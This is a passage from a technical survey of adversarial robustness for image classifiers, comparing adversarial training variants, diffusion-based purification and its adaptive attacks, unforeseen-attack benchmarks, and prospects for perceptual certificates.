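A defender can also train on specific image edits. In generalised adversarial training (GAT), Hsiung and colleagues train on the chains of edits used in their attack, which combine changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with l_infinity noise. The inner maximisation adjusts each edit with seven steps of PGD, and the edits are applied in either a random or an optimised order. Training from scratch was unstable, so they start from a network already trained on l_infinity noise. The ImageNet run took about three days on 64 GPUs.

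All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s, and the attacker optimises the order of the edits. GAT uses an optimised order on CIFAR-10 and a random one on ImageNet.

| Data and training | Unaltered | Five edits | Five edits and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT (own network) | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
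| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, l_infinity | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Against the five edits without noise, norm-based adversarial training did worse than no adversarial training. PAT did slightly worse still, so its protection does not generalise to these edits. Several edits in a row can probably take an image well outside the LPIPS bound that PAT trains on.

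GAT did best by a wide margin, and its clean accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the l_infinity network it started from. But it was tested on the same six operations it had trained on, and norm-trained networks also do well against norm attacks. The result doesn't show that GAT would withstand a warp, a change of texture or a redrawn background.

### Training on images from a diffusion model

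AdvDiffuser, the attack that alternates denoising with PGD, gives defenders good reason to consider more than norm-bounded attacks. Xinquan Chen and colleagues ran it with white-box access on three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which kept between 29% and 38% accuracy under norm attacks at 4/255. AdvDiffuser reduced their accuracy to between 0.2% and 0.6%, at an average LPIPS of only 0.05. Unlike the tests on old Inception networks, this test shows that a diffusion attack can defeat networks with real resistance to norm attacks.

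Three CIFAR-10 networks trained on images made with AdvDiffuser. The first used altered photographs, the second used images generated from scratch, and the third used both. A fourth network, trained on l_2 attacks, served as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Test | Altered photographs | From scratch | Both | l_2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
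| Unaltered | 81.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 33.4 |
| l_2, 1 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| JPEG frequencies | 3.0 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Recolouring | 39.0 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Warping | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| LPA | 35.6 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

The 35.6% accuracy under LPA is hard to believe, although it would be a large improvement on the 9.8% that the best PAT network kept. Warping reduced the same network to 1.5%, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests LPA was at least as damaging as warping on every network. Perhaps the bound on LPA was tighter here, or the trained networks gave it misleading gradients. Testing a different attack with the same LPIPS bound would help to distinguish these explanations.

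Accuracy under all the attacks together can't exceed accuracy under the worst one, so the combined accuracy of the three AdvDiffuser networks is at most 1.5%, 6.8% and 2.4%. These figures are far below PAT's 27.8%, but the two studies may have used different attack strengths, and PAT's figure leaves out the JPEG attack. The comparison doesn't include AdvDiffuser or any other diffusion attack, so it doesn't show whether training on diffusion-made images protects a network against more of them.

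### Diffusion purification

In the tests of PAT and GAT, the attacker computed gradients through the defended network. Computing them is harder when a random process cleans the image before it is classified. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to an image up to a chosen level and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model, trained on ordinary photographs, should not restore them.

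Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of 41 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attacker has raised some pixels by 8 steps and lowered their neighbours by 8. A diffusion model has learned that neighbouring pixels on a plain wall have similar colours, so it in effect averages them, and the attacker's changes cancel.

If the attacker instead raises every pixel in a 50 by 50 patch of the wall by 8 steps, averaging the 2,500 pixels cuts the noise from 41 steps to 41/50, or about 0.8. The shift is then ten times the remaining noise, and the model restores the wall in its new colour because walls of that colour also exist. More noise would hide the shift, but it would also hide details that the classifier needs.

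Changes of content are even harder for purification to remove, because the objects that AdvDiff or ACA generates are already likely under a diffusion model. Diff-PGD goes further and optimises its image to survive the denoising.

Early tests overstated DiffPure's robustness, even against small noise. Its gradient is difficult to use in an attack because computing it through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes it from one run to the next. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that most earlier tests avoided this problem by using BPDA, an attack that runs the purifier forwards but does not use its true gradient. DiffPure's own test used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards, but the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

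*DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the photograph-editing attack of the same name, presents a stronger adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.64% under the adjoint attack and 46.88% under the new one. The best purifiers without a diffusion model reached about 65%, below DiffPure's first figure but well above its second, although they were not tested against the same attack.

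*ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, argues that the adaptive tests of DiffPure are still insufficient. Its test uses PGD with the full gradient. It stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest to save memory, and it averages the gradient over many runs of the purifier to handle the randomness. All of these adaptive tests use norm-bounded noise, the case that suits purification best, so a high score would be only weak evidence of robustness to colour shifts or redrawn scenes.

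### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

A defence can look more general than it is if its designers test it only on attacks they chose. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed ImageNet-UA, a fixed set of attacks that defenders should not train on. For each attack, the score compares a network's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training on that attack. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as the best network trained on the attack.

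Training against larger perturbations in one norm can reduce average protection against other attacks. In tests on ImageNet-100, raising the l_infinity training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against l_infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score against six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. The best l_2-trained network averaged 50.7.

The 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses eight main attacks and averages the accuracy under them. The attacks overlay wood grain, snow, striped noise or coloured polygons, warp or pixelate the picture, shift its colour channels in bands, or alter its JPEG frequencies. All eight use the network's gradients. A human study checked that the images keep their class at the standard strength. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

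| Network | Unaltered | l_infinity, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large transformer) | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |
| ViT-base, l_infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, l_infinity training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50, l_2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
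| ResNet-50, l_infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DINOv2 has the highest average without any adversarial training, but no network in the table averages 30%. (The paper elsewhere lists DINOv2's l_infinity accuracy as 27.7%, probably a mix-up with the average.) The averages don't show that the l_infinity-trained transformer does far better against JPEG changes, which resemble the noise it trained on, while DINOv2 does far better against polygons. On a ResNet-50, adversarial training still helps a lot, so good general training and adversarial training may protect against different things.

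*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks CIFAR-10 defences under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including recolouring, warping and both LPIPS attacks. A network trained with Fast-LPA is among the top entries on its 2023 leaderboard. Most of the benchmark's attacks need gradients, so its rankings may be unreliable for defences that make gradients hard to compute, such as purification. Among ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, Hsiung and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.36 to 0.38) between rankings under AutoAttack and rankings under their own composed edits. But rankings under the random-order and optimised-order versions of their attack correlated even less with each other (0.16), so some of the disagreement is probably noise among networks with similar scores.

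Neither benchmark covers attacks that use images from a generative model. Kaufmann and colleagues leave them out because they are hard to bound and can be unstable. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, says that most research on unforeseen attacks concerns imperceptible changes, although visible ones matter too. It also notes that there is little theory to predict which new attacks a given defence will withstand.

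### What a perceptual certificate would need

A certificate would replace such tests with a proof, but the proof has to cover the right set of images. This is at least conceivable for edits with few settings, and Mohapatra and colleagues have studied certificates for semantic changes. A hue shift has one setting, so a verifier could divide its range into 100 short intervals and bound the classifier's scores on each. For five edits combined, it would have to check 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of intervals for each of the 120 possible orders of the edits. Practical methods would therefore have to bound much larger regions.

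A certificate for LPIPS is surprisingly easy to write down for one kind of classifier. Suppose the classifier takes the same vector φ(x) that LPIPS compares, and scores each class by a weighted sum of its entries. Let w be the difference between the weights for the right class and those for a rival. An altered image can then reduce the right class's lead by at most

‖w‖ · d(x, x′)

If the lead is 2 and ‖w‖ is 5, no image within an LPIPS distance of 0.4 can reverse that lead. But Ghazanfari and colleagues found that a pixel change of 0.05 can raise the LPIPS distance above 0.5 on nearly every photograph. This certificate would therefore exclude many images that look much like the original.

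The metric therefore needs a guarantee of its own, such as a proven limit K on how fast it can rise:

d(x, x′) ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖_2

With K = 0.1, the certificate at 0.4 would cover every pixel change with an l_2 norm of up to 4, as well as any larger change with a metric distance of 0.4 or less. R-LPIPS has no such bound. It resists the attacks its designers tried, but they leave guarantees for a perceptual metric to future work.

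Even with both proofs, the certificate would concern the metric and not human vision. Studies with viewers can estimate how often people notice changes at a given distance, but only for the attacks and photographs in the study. A certified region that is too large would also force errors like those on the hand-edited MNIST digits. Pictures generated from scratch would still have no labelled original to certify around.
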